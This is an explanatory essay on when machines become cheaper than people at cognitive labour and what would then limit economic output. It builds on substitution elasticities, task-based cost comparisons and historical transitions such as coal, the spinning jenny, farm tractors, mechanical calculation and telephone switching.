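# When machines become the cheaper source of a general input: the tipping point and how to model it

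## General inputs and what it means for one to limit an economy

Every good or service is produced from a combination of inputs: materials, land, machines, energy and people's work. Most inputs matter to only a few industries. A general input is one that nearly every industry uses. Mechanical power is the standard example, because farms, mines, mills and ships all need things pushed, lifted or turned. Calculation is another, since banks, shipyards and tax offices all need to calculate. Cognitive labour here means the thinking part of work, whether a person or a machine does it, and it is used more widely than either mechanical power or calculation.

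People and animals once supplied much of the mechanical power, and people did the calculating. Machines now do nearly all of both because they are cheaper. With artificial intelligence (AI), machines may come to do nearly all cognitive labour for the same reason. Economists who study that possibility want to know what would happen to output and wages, and what would limit production in place of the shortage of people that mostly limits it today.

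If indigo became free, makers of blue cloth would save what they spend on it and sell somewhat more cloth, but hardly anyone else would notice. Free mechanical power, by contrast, would cut costs for spinners, millers and railways, and then for everyone who buys from them.

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up a small percentage of economic activity in rich countries, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them does little for the whole economy. Radical nanotechnology would mainly lower the cost of the capital that manufacturers use, and manufacturing was by then under 10 per cent of US output. By contrast, wages, which pay for human time and attention, made up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries, and Hanson thought that much of the remaining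 third was indirectly labour cost.

How widely an economy uses an input doesn't determine how much that input limits the economy. Nearly every firm uses energy, so it is about as general as an input can be, yet Hanson could count it among the minor sectors.

### Marginal product, substitutes and complements

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it when everything else stays the same. A bakery with one oven might sell forty more loaves a day after hiring a third baker but only four more after hiring a fourth, because the fourth spends the morning waiting for the oven. In a competitive market, firms pay each input roughly its marginal product, because if one firm paid less, another would offer more (Trammell and Korinek, 2020, *Economic growth under transformative AI*).

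Marginal product is easily confused with output per worker, which is an average. Wassily Leontief's chapter in the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), reprinted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2015), shows how misleading the average can be. He imagined a telephone exchange that gradually replaces its 1,500 operators with automatic switches while the number of calls stays constant. Calls per operator rise with each replacement and become infinite when the last operator leaves, so labour appears more productive even as the exchange's need for it falls to zero.

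Two inputs are substitutes when one can readily replace the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how readily buyers switch between them. If the price of one input falls by 1 per cent relative to the other, σ is the percentage by which buyers increase the quantity of that input relative to the other. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, because no discount on left shoes would persuade anyone to buy more left shoes than right ones. When σ is very high, buyers take whichever input is cheaper.

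When the elasticity of substitution between an input and other inputs is below 1, the input's price falls so steeply as it becomes more plentiful that its share of total spending shrinks. Trammell and Korinek point out that food behaves this way, since people spent a larger part of their income on it when it was scarce. Above 1, the share grows, as it did for factory goods during the Industrial Revolution. They replaced handmade goods so easily that people spent more of their income on them as they became plentiful.

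A small example shows what a σ below 1 does to output. Suppose an insurance office settles claims by combining two tasks, calculation and the inspection of damaged property. The usual formula for such cases has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (A^ρ + B^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, A is the amount of calculation, and B is the amount of inspection. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/A + 1/B). The office begins with 90 units of calculation and 10 of inspection.

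| Calculation | Inspection | Output | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 9.0 | – |
| 180 | 10 | 9.5 | +5% |
| unlimited | 10 | 10.0 | +11% |
| 90 | 20 | 16.4 | +82% |
| 90 | 810 | 81.0 | nine times as much |

Doubling the calculation barely raises output, and even an unlimited free supply of it would add only 11 per cent, because ten units of inspection can support no more than ten units of output. This ceiling comes from the value of σ. If σ were exactly 1 and the office started from the same balance between the tasks, every doubling of calculation would add about 7 per cent to output, without limit.

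Trammell and Korinek report estimates from many places and periods that put σ for labour and capital as a whole well below 1. People did nearly all the thinking in those economies, so it is unclear how far the estimates apply to an economy in which machines do much of it.

### A test for the limiting input

An input limits an economy when its scarcity holds output back. To find it, raise each input by 1 per cent in turn, leave the others alone, and see which addition raises output most. In the insurance office at its starting point, 1 per cent more calculation raises output by 0.1 per cent, and 1 per cent more inspection raises it by 0.9 per cent. Inspection is the limiting input. (To say that the office is "gated by" inspection means the same thing.)

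If the office pays each input its marginal product, the same figures appear in its accounts, with calculation earning 10 per cent of the revenue and inspection 90 per cent. An input's share of income equals its score on the test wherever markets are competitive and doubling all inputs doubles output. Hanson's two-thirds figure therefore suggests that 1 per cent more labour would raise a rich country's output by about two-thirds of 1 per cent, which is more than a 1 per cent increase in all other inputs would add.

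Income shares are a poorer guide where firms have the power to set prices or wages. The ranking also depends on how inputs are grouped. "Labour" covers both surgeons and cleaners, and if it were split into a thousand occupations, none of them would come near the top.

Cheap inputs cause the most confusion because they can be indispensable without limiting output. The insurance office cannot settle any claims without calculation, since output is zero when A is zero. Yet an extra unit of calculation adds only 0.01 to output, compared with 0.81 for an extra unit of inspection. An input is indispensable if production would stop without it, but the test measures how much a small addition would raise output. Much the same is true of energy in rich countries, where production depends on it but slightly more would add little to output.

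That conclusion holds only for the current quantities. If the office's calculation falls from 90 units to 9, output falls by almost half and calculation narrowly becomes the limiting input. An energy crisis has a similar effect on a country's economy.

The last row of the table shows the same reversal, but here it comes from an increase in inspection, from 10 units to 810, with calculation unchanged. Now 1 per cent more calculation adds 0.9 per cent to output, while 1 per cent more inspection adds 0.1 per cent. The office does eighty-one times as much inspection as before but produces only nine times the output.

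### The thesis in three steps

Put AI in place of the new supply of inspection, and the whole economy in place of the office, and the result is the thesis under examination:

1. Machines become the cheapest source of cognitive labour.
2. Human labour stops being the limiting input.
3. Some other input takes its place, and the growth of output comes to depend mainly on how fast the supply of that input can grow.

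No step follows automatically from the one before. Machines could become cheaper than people at most kinds of thinking while a few necessary tasks still required people. If those tasks were complements to all the rest, people would be the limiting input, like the ten units of inspection, and would limit the economy more than ever. The second step therefore happens only if machines are close substitutes for people in nearly every task that matters, or if the economy can largely do without the tasks that still require people.

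Part of the third step is arithmetic. If doubling all inputs doubles output, the scores on the 1 per cent test always add up to 1, so any fall in labour's score must be matched by a rise in the others. The dispute is over which input gains and how far ahead of the others it ends up, and this depends on σ between cognitive labour and the other inputs. If σ is exactly 1, each input keeps the same score however plentiful thinking becomes, and cognitive labour as a whole (now mostly done by machines) matters as much as ever. If σ is below 1, the scores of the inputs that have stayed scarce rise. Trammell and Korinek state that when strong complements grow at different rates, output growth converges in the long run to that of the slowest-growing input, whose share of income approaches 100 per cent.

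The input that limits an economy has changed before. Before the Industrial Revolution, Anton Korinek writes in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, land was the critical bottleneck, and labour was the reproducible input, because population grew when food allowed. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, he says that production then came to depend on machines combined with labour, and land stopped being the bottleneck. His slides in JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) call what the next bottleneck will be the "ultimate question". They divide scarce inputs into those that industry can reproduce, such as robots and compute (computing power), and those it cannot, such as land, energy and raw materials.

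### Where the idea comes from

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, had long held that labour-saving machinery benefited every class. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to say that he had been wrong about the workers. In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages and makes £2,000 in profit. One year he has half his workers build a machine. His profit stays the same, but he has only £5,500 for wages the following year, so many of his workers lose their jobs.

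In the same chapter, Ricardo describes horses replacing workers: a farmer might gain by taking the food that supports fifty labourers and giving it to horses instead. "Machinery and labour are in constant competition," he wrote, adding that employers often cannot use machinery until wages rise, which is an early version of the cost condition. However, he stopped well short of the second step. He expected new savings to re-employ many of the displaced workers, and he assumed that machines would always need people to build and run them.

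Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI research, dropped that assumption. In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, quoted in Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), he predicted, wrongly, that in much less than twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations". He still expected people to have work because of comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do the work at which it is relatively best. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers and only a hundred times faster than stenographers, he reasoned, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage* attributes to him a 1965 passage that draws the general conclusion that people and machines can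 both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity.

That is correct, but comparative advantage determines only who does which job, not the wage, which could still be too low to live on.

Leontief addressed this point by comparing workers to horses, a comparison that *Learning (more) from horse employment history* dates to 1966. In the 1983 chapter he granted that lower wages could delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors. But tractors keep improving, and there is a limit to how little a horse can eat. He expected the role of humans as the most important factor of production to diminish in the same way, which is nearly identical to the second step. The long rise in American unemployment that had seemed to support him ended in the early 1980s, and events went against him for the next few decades.

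Any version of the thesis has to explain why machines raised wages for so long if they will eventually lower them. Hanson offered an explanation in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, a draft he announced on 30 September 1998 and later expanded into *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. He proposed that jobs are complements to one another, while a person and a machine are substitutes within any single job. As long as machines do only a few jobs, improving them mostly makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, and wages rise. Once machines do most jobs, the substitution effect can outweigh the complementary one, and wages may fall as fast as computer prices.

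The third step hardly appears in the draft. Hanson assumed that industry could make machine workers as fast as demand required, and he paid little attention to what might then run short. By the time of the IEEE Spectrum article, he had at least one candidate, space, which would become the scarce input again. He pictured billions of tiny machine workers packed into the volume of a skyscraper and paying rents that would shut out most humans.

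## When a machine is cheaper than a person

The thesis first claims that each task has its own price crossing, the point at which a machine can do a unit of work of given quality at a lower total cost than a person. Most of the difficulty lies in holding quality constant and counting every cost.

Economists usually make the comparison in a task model, where output comes from many tasks and firms give each one to whichever of labour or machines is cheaper. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, began this line of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The Race Between Machine and Man*, which a journal published in 2018, added new tasks at which people have the advantage. In such models a firm uses a machine for a task when

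a / r ≥ b / w

Here a is how much of the task the machine does in an hour, r is the machine's hourly rental price, b is how much of the task a worker does in an hour, and w is the hourly wage. The rental price applies even if the firm owns the machine, because the machine wears out and the money tied up in it could earn interest elsewhere.

A machine can pass this test even if it is slower than a person. Suppose a sorting machine sorts 200 letters an hour and rents for $4 an hour, while a clerk sorts 900 and earns $20. The machine sorts 50 letters per dollar and the clerk 45, so the machine is cheaper. Where clerks earn $5 an hour, a clerk sorts 180 letters per dollar and is cheaper than the machine. Zeira found a similar pattern between countries, with firms adopting labour-saving machines only where productivity, and therefore the wage, is high.

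### Four events that people run together

Automation involves four events: a machine becomes able to do a task, it becomes cheaper than a person, firms adopt it, and machines end up doing most of that kind of work. These events can be decades apart, though people often treat them as one. The term "price crossing" refers only to the second.

The American telephone company AT&T is a well-documented case. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how it replaced the operators who connected calls by hand, and their *Answering the Call of Automation* measures the main wave of replacement.

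| Event | Telephone switching |
|---|---|
| A machine can do the task | Invention of mechanical switching, 1889 |
| The machine is cheaper | Large cities first, small exchanges decades later |
| The firm adopts it | AT&T's first dial telephones, 1919 |
| Machines do most of the work | Over half the network converted between 1920 and 1940; last operators replaced in 1978 |

Machine switching became cheaper than telephone operators at different times in different places, depending on the size of the exchange. It saved little in small towns, but a large city had billions of possible connections, and manual switching needed more and more operators as the network grew.

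Computer vision showed a similar gap between ability and cost. MIT CSAIL's *Rethinking AI's impact* reports a 2024 finding that only about 23 per cent of the wages paid for vision tasks went to work that firms could profitably automate. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which draws on the same research, predicts that firms will quickly automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, then the rest more slowly as costs fall or business models change.

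Firms may also be slow to use a machine after it becomes cheaper than a person. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the tasks that AI affects from the share of them that firms actually do with AI. In its middle scenario, AI affects 30 per cent of the economy's tasks at the start of 2030, but firms use it only 40 per cent of the time for those tasks, so AI performs 12 per cent of the work.

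### The cost of an accepted result

Buyers of AI work pay for attempts, but what they need is results they can use. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, divide the cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of one correct result. A system that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and for a system that never succeeds the cost is infinite. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, add the cost of an expert's time to review each attempt:

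cost per accepted result = (run cost + checking cost) / success rate

Suppose a report takes a person two hours at $60 an hour.

| Who writes the report | Run cost | Checking cost | Success rate | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | – | – | – | $120 |
| Machine, easy to check | $3 | $15 | 0.5 | $36 |
| Machine, hard to check | $3 | $45 | 0.25 | $192 |

The machine is now cheaper for the report that is easy to check, but the person is still cheaper for the other one. That would be true even if the machine were free, because checking alone costs $180 per accepted report. In GDPval, the same calculation reduced GPT-5's cost advantage over experts from a factor of 474 to 1.63.

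A buyer might prefer to let the machine try once and give the job to the person if it fails. The break-even point is the same. An attempt at the hard-to-check report costs $48 and saves $120 if it succeeds, so it is worth making only if the machine succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time.

Dividing by the success rate assumes that each attempt is independent of the last. If the machine always succeeds at half of the easy-to-check reports and never at the other half, retrying is pointless. The buyer then does best to try once and pay the person for the failures, at an average cost of $78 rather than $36. That is still well below the person's $120, but it saves only half as much.

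The formula also assumes that checkers catch every error. To account for the ones they miss, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes dividing the saving per task by the number of extra errors per task that get through. The machine saves $84 on each easy-to-check report. If two in every hundred accepted reports contain an error that the person would not have made, the machine is worth using only if such an error costs less than $4,200. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out catastrophic mistakes. The figures also leave out the cost of reviewing the human expert's work, which biases the comparison against the machine.

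As machines become more reliable, checking their work can stop being worthwhile. In Lijo's example, checking a draft takes five minutes on average, repairing an error takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is therefore not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85 per cent of drafts contain an error. But Lijo calculates that the buyer would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low.

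### Hard cases for the definition

Workers may accept lower pay to keep the work. If checking an easy-to-check report still costs $15, a person paid $18 an hour costs the same as the machine, $36 per report. But if checkers' pay falls along with everyone else's, the machine's cost falls too, and the two cost the same only at $4 an hour. For the hard-to-check report, the wage doesn't change which is cheaper, because each accepted report takes three hours of checking and a person could write it in two.

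Lower wages can therefore postpone a crossing, as Leontief granted, or even reverse one. More expensive machines can do the same. Korinek and colleagues note that a firm would return automated work to people if the machine's rental price rose, relative to wages, by more than its original cost advantage. A crossing holds only at current prices, and those prices depend partly on how much work machines already do. Machines can also raise wages. Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* describes an economy in which high wages encourage firms to use machines and the machines raise wages further, which would make later crossings happen sooner.

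Differences in quality are harder to deal with, because the same machine may be cheaper than a person for one buyer but not for another. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated the output of 41 language models, the newest from 2025, on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They judged 60 per cent of the responses good enough to use without edits, 49.7 per cent at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 per cent better than an average worker's. At those success rates, the machine's hard-to-check report would cost $80, $97 or $178 respectively. At $120, the person would keep only the buyers who want better-than-average work, and might well charge them more than $60 an hour.

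Some of the costs fall on people outside the firm. According to the Richmond Fed, managers at AT&T's Bell telephone companies thought that operators gave better service than any machine could. They also saw that automatic switching made customers do the work of dialing. A full comparison would count the customers' time, but a firm has little reason to count it unless customers complain or leave.

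Switching has fixed costs too. AT&T had built its prices, billing, equipment and customer relations around operators, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that automation began only after the company and the technology had adapted to each other. For AI, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, point to the cost of training or adapting a model for a particular task, which makes the model's advantage depend on how much of that task there is to do. If it costs $50,000 to adapt a system to a firm's easy-to-check reports, the firm recovers the money after about 600 of them. That takes three weeks for a firm that writes 10,000 a year and twelve years for one that writes 50. A supplier that sells the same system to many firms can spread the cost, which can make the machine cheaper than a person for small firms as well.

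Finally, some buyers want a person, as a congregation might want a human priest. We can treat this preference as a difference in quality and put a price on it. A client who would pay more than $84 extra for a human-written report should stay with the person, and everyone else should switch. If a buyer wouldn't accept a machine's work at any price, the machine's success rate for that buyer is zero and the crossing never happens.

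### One crossing or thousands

A general input goes into thousands of tasks, and machines are better at some than at others. If we order the tasks by how cheaply a machine does each one compared with a person, the frontier is the point where the two costs are equal. It advances when machines improve, machine rental gets cheaper or wages rise, and it retreats when wages fall. Mertens and colleagues found that success rates at their lowest standard ranged from 49.8 per cent in legal work to 69 per cent in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair, so even with identical wages and checking costs, the frontier would reach some occupations well before others. It can also fall within a task, since a machine may review a routine contract cheaply but not an unusual one.

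Cognitive labour could be said to have a single tipping point if machines became cheaper than people at different tasks so close together in time that it amounted to one event. This is more plausible for AI than it was for earlier machines, because the same system can do many kinds of work and one improvement can lower the cost of all of them. The tipping point could also be set by convention, such as the date when machines become cheaper for half of all cognitive work, measured by the wages paid for it. That would help track progress, but nothing in the economy would have to change on that date.

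A better candidate for the tipping point, taken from the second step of the thesis, is the point after which the tasks left to people no longer hold back output. Counting the tasks where machines have become cheaper than people cannot locate this point, because a few necessary tasks may matter more than all the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces many disagreements among economists to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do *nearly all* economically valuable tasks more cost-effectively than people.

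### Why switching at equal cost gains nothing

Suppose the machine's cost per accepted report falls gradually, and a firm switches on the day it reaches $120. The firm saves nothing by switching, because it was already paying $120. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prove the same result for a whole economy. In their equation for productivity growth, the contribution of newly automated tasks depends on the difference between their cost with labour and their cost with machines. If costs change smoothly, firms automate each task exactly when the two costs are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity.

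The gain from switching comes later. If the machine's cost keeps falling by 20 per cent a year while the person's stays at $120, the firm saves $24 a report after one year, $43 after two and $59 after three. Switching matters because it moves the task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve faster. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people in the American industries they studied.

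The amount of growth credited to automation therefore depends partly on how it is counted. Jones and Tonetti compare this to asking how much new firms contribute to growth. New firms contribute very little if a firm counts as new only in its first year, and nearly everything if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new.

The result depends on costs changing smoothly, and with AI they may not. Developers release new models at intervals, and a release that cut the cost of a report from $192 to $36 would skip the point where the machine and the person cost the same. The firm would save $84 on the first report. A firm that adopts late also gains immediately, because the machine has been getting cheaper while the firm waited.

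Switching to a machine can cost the worker a lot even when it saves the buyer almost nothing. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, the entire wage bill for an automated piece of work moves to the owners of capital, however small the saving. If a person charges $120 and the machine costs $119.99, none of which pays for checking, the buyer saves one cent and the person loses $120 of work.

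## Earlier cases: muscle power, farm horses and calculation by hand

Several price crossings happened long enough ago for historians to measure what followed. Some records include prices and others only quantities, and we have to infer which input was limiting production at the time.

### Coal and muscle

In sixteenth-century England, almost all energy came from land. People, horses and oxen needed food or fodder to work, and heat came from burning wood, so more motion or heat required more fields or forest. In a VoxEU column, the historian Tony Wrigley explains that this is why Adam Smith and Ricardo expected growth to stop. Land was fixed while labour and capital could grow, and it supplied wool, leather and timber as well as food. Metal production also depended on land, because smelters burned charcoal, which is made from wood.

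Coal also began as plants, but they had grown over geological ages, so burning it did not take land away from food or wool. Wrigley's VoxEU column gives estimates for England and Wales, shown here in thousands of terajoules a year:

| Decade | Muscle (people and animals) | Firewood | Coal | Coal's share of all energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 36 | 21 | 7 | 11% |
| 1650–59 | 54 | 22 | 39 | 33% |
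| 1700–09 | 60 | 22 | 84 | 50% |
| 1800–09 | 76 | 19 | 409 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 118 | 2 | 1,689 | 92% |

Coal took nearly three centuries to rise from 11 to 92 per cent of energy use. Its use grew by only about 1.7 per cent a year between 1560 and 1800, according to *England’s early energy transition to fossil fuels*, and demand came from processes that needed heat rather than from steam engines. Wrigley describes the pace of change in England as "more often measured than hectic" in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010).

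Muscle power more than tripled in absolute terms because the population grew more than fivefold. Its share fell from 55 to 6 per cent only because coal use grew much faster.

These totals mix heat with motion and include no prices, so they don't show when steam became cheaper than muscle. Coal easily replaced wood for heating salt pans and dye vats. Replacing wood in iron smelting took many decades of trial and error because impurities from the coal spoiled the metal. Until the early eighteenth century, people and animals still did most of the pushing and lifting, and coal supplied only heat. The steam engine then made it possible to use coal for motion as well.

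Wrigley calculates that if ironmakers had kept using charcoal, their output in the mid-nineteenth century would have required woodland over the entire surface of Britain. In *The Path to Sustained Growth*, he makes the same point about building and running railways. Once coal had removed the limit set by woodland, output depended mainly on workers and the machines they built.

Smith and Ricardo identified the limiting input correctly. Their mistake was to assume that nothing could substitute for it, even though coal already supplied more than half of the country's energy by their time. Anyone who names the next limiting input today could make the same mistake.

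### Why the spinning jenny paid in Britain

Prices are available for the spinning jenny, a smaller machine that James Hargreaves invented in the mid-1760s. It let one woman spin many threads at once, but she still turned it by hand, so it saved working time rather than muscle power. British spinners were using about 20,000 jennies by 1788. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories with state support, even though the French government had obtained one from Lancashire in 1771 and tried to popularise it.

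Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, explains the difference by relative prices. He finds the rate of return r at which the savings from a jenny just repay its purchase price:

J = Σ (w·ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, summed over the ten years the machine lasts

J is the price of the jenny, w a spinner's daily wage, ΔL the days of work saved each year, and m the yearly cost of repairs. Most spinners worked part-time. In Allen's central case, a woman spins for 40 per cent of a full day, 250 days a year. The jenny triples what she spins in an hour, so she can produce the same yarn with about 67 fewer full days of work a year.

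| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 70 shillings | 140 livres |
| Wages saved per year | 35 shillings | 30 livres |
| Repairs per year | 7 shillings | 14 livres |
| Rate of return | 38% | 2.5% |
| Days a year it must save to return 15% | 40 | 93 |

Other investments returned about 15 per cent. The last row gives the price crossing as the number of days of work a jenny had to save each year to match that return. The jenny saved 67 days, which was more than enough in England but too few in France. For India, Allen calculates a return of −5.2 per cent, though he had to estimate the price of an Indian jenny from the prices of other goods.

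He also had to estimate many other figures. He took the repair costs from a similar machine that Indian villagers used in the 1950s, and set the price of a cottage jenny at half that of a large workshop model. The ranking of the countries holds under other assumptions. In the nine combinations he tried, the English return ranged from 12 to 59 per cent, and the French return reached 15 per cent only once.

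A bigger weakness is that, in his formula, the spinner makes the same amount of yarn in less time. If she worked the same hours and sold three times as much yarn at the old price, the French return would exceed 50 per cent. The price would have fallen as more spinners did this, but the first buyers of the jenny might have done very well. Allen's evidence suggests that English spinners did earn more. Women with jennies reported earning 8 to 10 shillings a week in 1780, about twice what a full-time spinner made on a wheel. His calculation is therefore a better explanation of why the English were keen to adopt the jenny than of why the French were reluctant.

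By 1790, about 25 years after the jenny was invented, workshops with machines of around 80 spindles had driven out the cottage jenny. British imports of raw cotton had risen from about 3 million pounds a year in the 1750s to 18 million in 1786, so the supply of cotton had not held spinning back much.

### Farm horses and tractors

American farmers used horses and tractors side by side for half a century. They had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. This slow switch is puzzling because tractors, adjusted for inflation, were about as cheap in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s. The economist Sally Clarke calculated that for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, there was another who didn't but should have.

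Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors, because early tractors were much worse than later ones. By their index, average tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Corn growers could not have given up their horses, however cheap tractors were, until more versatile models appeared in the 1930s.

Wages are the other part of their explanation. Farming with horses took more labour than farming with tractors, so horses became expensive to use when farm wages rose. Real farm wages barely changed between 1910 and 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950, when farmers began to buy tractors much faster.

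To test this, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers always choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labour and land, without delay, ignorance or trouble borrowing. With actual prices and wages, the model closely reproduces the slow start and later surge in tractors. It produces about 30 per cent too few tractors by the late 1950s if wages stay at their 1910 level, and far too few if tractor quality stays at its 1910 level.

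The fit is less impressive than it looks, because they adjusted general farm productivity every year to make the model's output match the real figure. Horses also disappear faster after 1940 in the model than they did on real farms. Still, the model shows that a switch can take decades even if everyone chooses the cheaper option all along.

Farms had 11.67 million full-time workers in 1910 and 5.97 million in 1960. Farmers could not easily get more land, but by the 1 per cent test it limited farming no more in 1968 than in the 1910s. In figures that Manuelli and Seshadri cite, land's share of farm output was about 20 per cent in the 1910s and 19 per cent in 1968, while labour's share fell from 38 to 27 per cent. One likely reason is that tractors need no fodder, so farmers could use the fields that had grown it for something else.

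### How far people resemble horses

Leontief's comparison between workers and horses holds up in one important way, since using either costs more than the wage or purchase price. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, found that changes in horse prices delayed the tractor somewhat, but in Manuelli and Seshadri's model they make hardly any difference. The animal itself was a small part of the cost of using it, and even a free horse needed feed and a driver. A person who worked for nothing would likewise still need equipment, supervision and someone to correct mistakes, and these alone could cost more than a machine.

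But the wage part of the explanation doesn't carry over as well. Horses became uneconomic partly because their drivers' wages rose. Those wages rose because human labour was scarce, and according to the thesis, that scarcity will end.

The decline in the number of horses is also a misleading guide to what would happen to people. Farmers bred fewer horses because they needed fewer, but people don't decide how many children to have based on employers' demand for labour. Unlike horses, people can also benefit from the machines that replace them, by owning shares in those machines or by voting to tax those who own more.

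People can also retrain. Former farm workers could look for other jobs, and the model of Manuelli and Seshadri accounts for most of the movement from farms to cities in this period. Horses could not retrain, and the car had taken much of their other work. Retraining helps only as long as there is enough other work that people do more cheaply than machines, and if the thesis is right, there may not be. Ownership and votes do not depend on such work, but they protect people's incomes rather than their wages. The history of horses is therefore a better guide to what might happen to people's wages than to their living standards.

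### Calculation by hand

Until the mid-twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared 253 devices with a clerk who needs seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers. A million seconds of this clerk's work is 278 hours. The table shows how long someone had to work, at the wages of the time, to pay for the same amount of calculation on a typical machine.

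| Period | Working time needed to pay for it |
|---|---|
| By hand | 278 hours |
| Late 19th century | 53 hours |
| 1900–1939 | 31 hours |
| 1940–1949 | 3 hours |
| 1950–1959 | 4 minutes |
| 1960–1969 | 10 seconds |
| 2000–2006 | 30 billionths of a second |

Calculating machines became cheaper than clerks early in this series. Estimates of the first machines' performance differ by up to a factor of three, so the late nineteenth-century figure alone doesn't prove that they were cheaper then, but sales suggest that they soon were. Manufacturers had made about 1,500 calculating machines in all by 1890, 8,200 by 1900 and 910,000 by 1920. In 1909 the Burroughs company, which sold adding machines, reported that a clerk paid eight dollars a week could add in a minute and a half with its machine what took nine minutes by hand.

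Skilled people could still compete with calculating machines as late as 1946. At a contest in Tokyo that year, a Japanese champion with an abacus beat the US Army's best local operator of an electric calculator in four events out of five. The result is weak evidence about the typical office, because ordinary abacus users were probably only about 10 per cent faster than someone working by hand.

Most of the fall in the cost of computing came after machines had already become cheaper than clerks. Nordhaus finds a sharp break in the trend around 1945. For the next six decades, the price of computing fell by about 37 per cent a year relative to wages, compared with about 6 per cent a year for electricity in its first half-century. (He reports logarithmic rates, converted here to ordinary ones.) *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost has continued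 to fall rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s. Jones and Tonetti's result would lead us to expect this pattern, in which there is little gain at the moment of switching to machines and a great deal later.

Nordhaus estimates that for every hour worked, the United States had about a thousandth of a clerk's worth of machine calculation in 1900, one clerk's worth by mid-century, and about a trillion clerks' worth by 2005.

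Output did not grow in proportion, partly because computers, software and office equipment were still only 2.3 per cent of the country's capital in 2000. Nordhaus suspects that the marginal product of computing fell about as fast as its cost. His series also leaves out the cost of software. People had to write the software and decide what was worth calculating.

### Telephone operators

AT&T should have been able to mechanise quickly. It made its own equipment, could raise capital easily and tested automatic switching almost continuously from 1907. But it had built its business around operators. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped confused callers.

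Even telephone numbers had to change. Callers in large cities used to ask for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, but they could not enter a name on a dial that had only ten numbers. AT&T put letters beside the numbers so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also had to supply new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial and hire mechanics.

In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, automating one task saves α/2 on each activity that involves it, and using matching methods for interdependent tasks saves β. Suppose an activity would cost 1 without either saving, α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. An all-manual system costs 0.80. If the firm automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.85, because the firm saves 0.15 by using the machine but loses the 0.20 saving from matching methods. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 0.50, but it has to buy new equipment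 throughout.

Most of the later delay came from smaller places, where machines saved little. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities had at least partly switched to dial service, compared with 31 per cent of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7 per cent of smaller ones. State-run telephone services were no quicker, with Britain's switch lasting from 1912 to 1976 and Australia's from 1912 to 1991.

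In this case we can identify the limiting input before the change, because AT&T was running short of operators. They made up more than half of its workforce in the 1920s, and one writer warned in 1930 that the company would soon need most of the young women in American cities. Automatic switching removed that limit. When a small or medium-sized city adopted it, the number of operators there fell by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30 per cent, even though the company took on more clerks and mechanics. *Answering the Call of Automation* finds that the loss of these jobs did not reduce overall employment among the young women who came of age later.

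### What carries over to cognitive labour

These cases give no standard speed for a shift from human to machine cognitive labour. A survey of 265 innovations, cited by Manuelli and Seshadri, found that most took 15 to 30 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of their eventual use. Coal took far longer, while the cottage jenny was adopted and abandoned within 25 years. The causes of delay are more useful than the dates. Farmers waited for better machines and higher wages, and AT&T had to rebuild much of its business first. These causes could also delay AI, and all of them can be measured.

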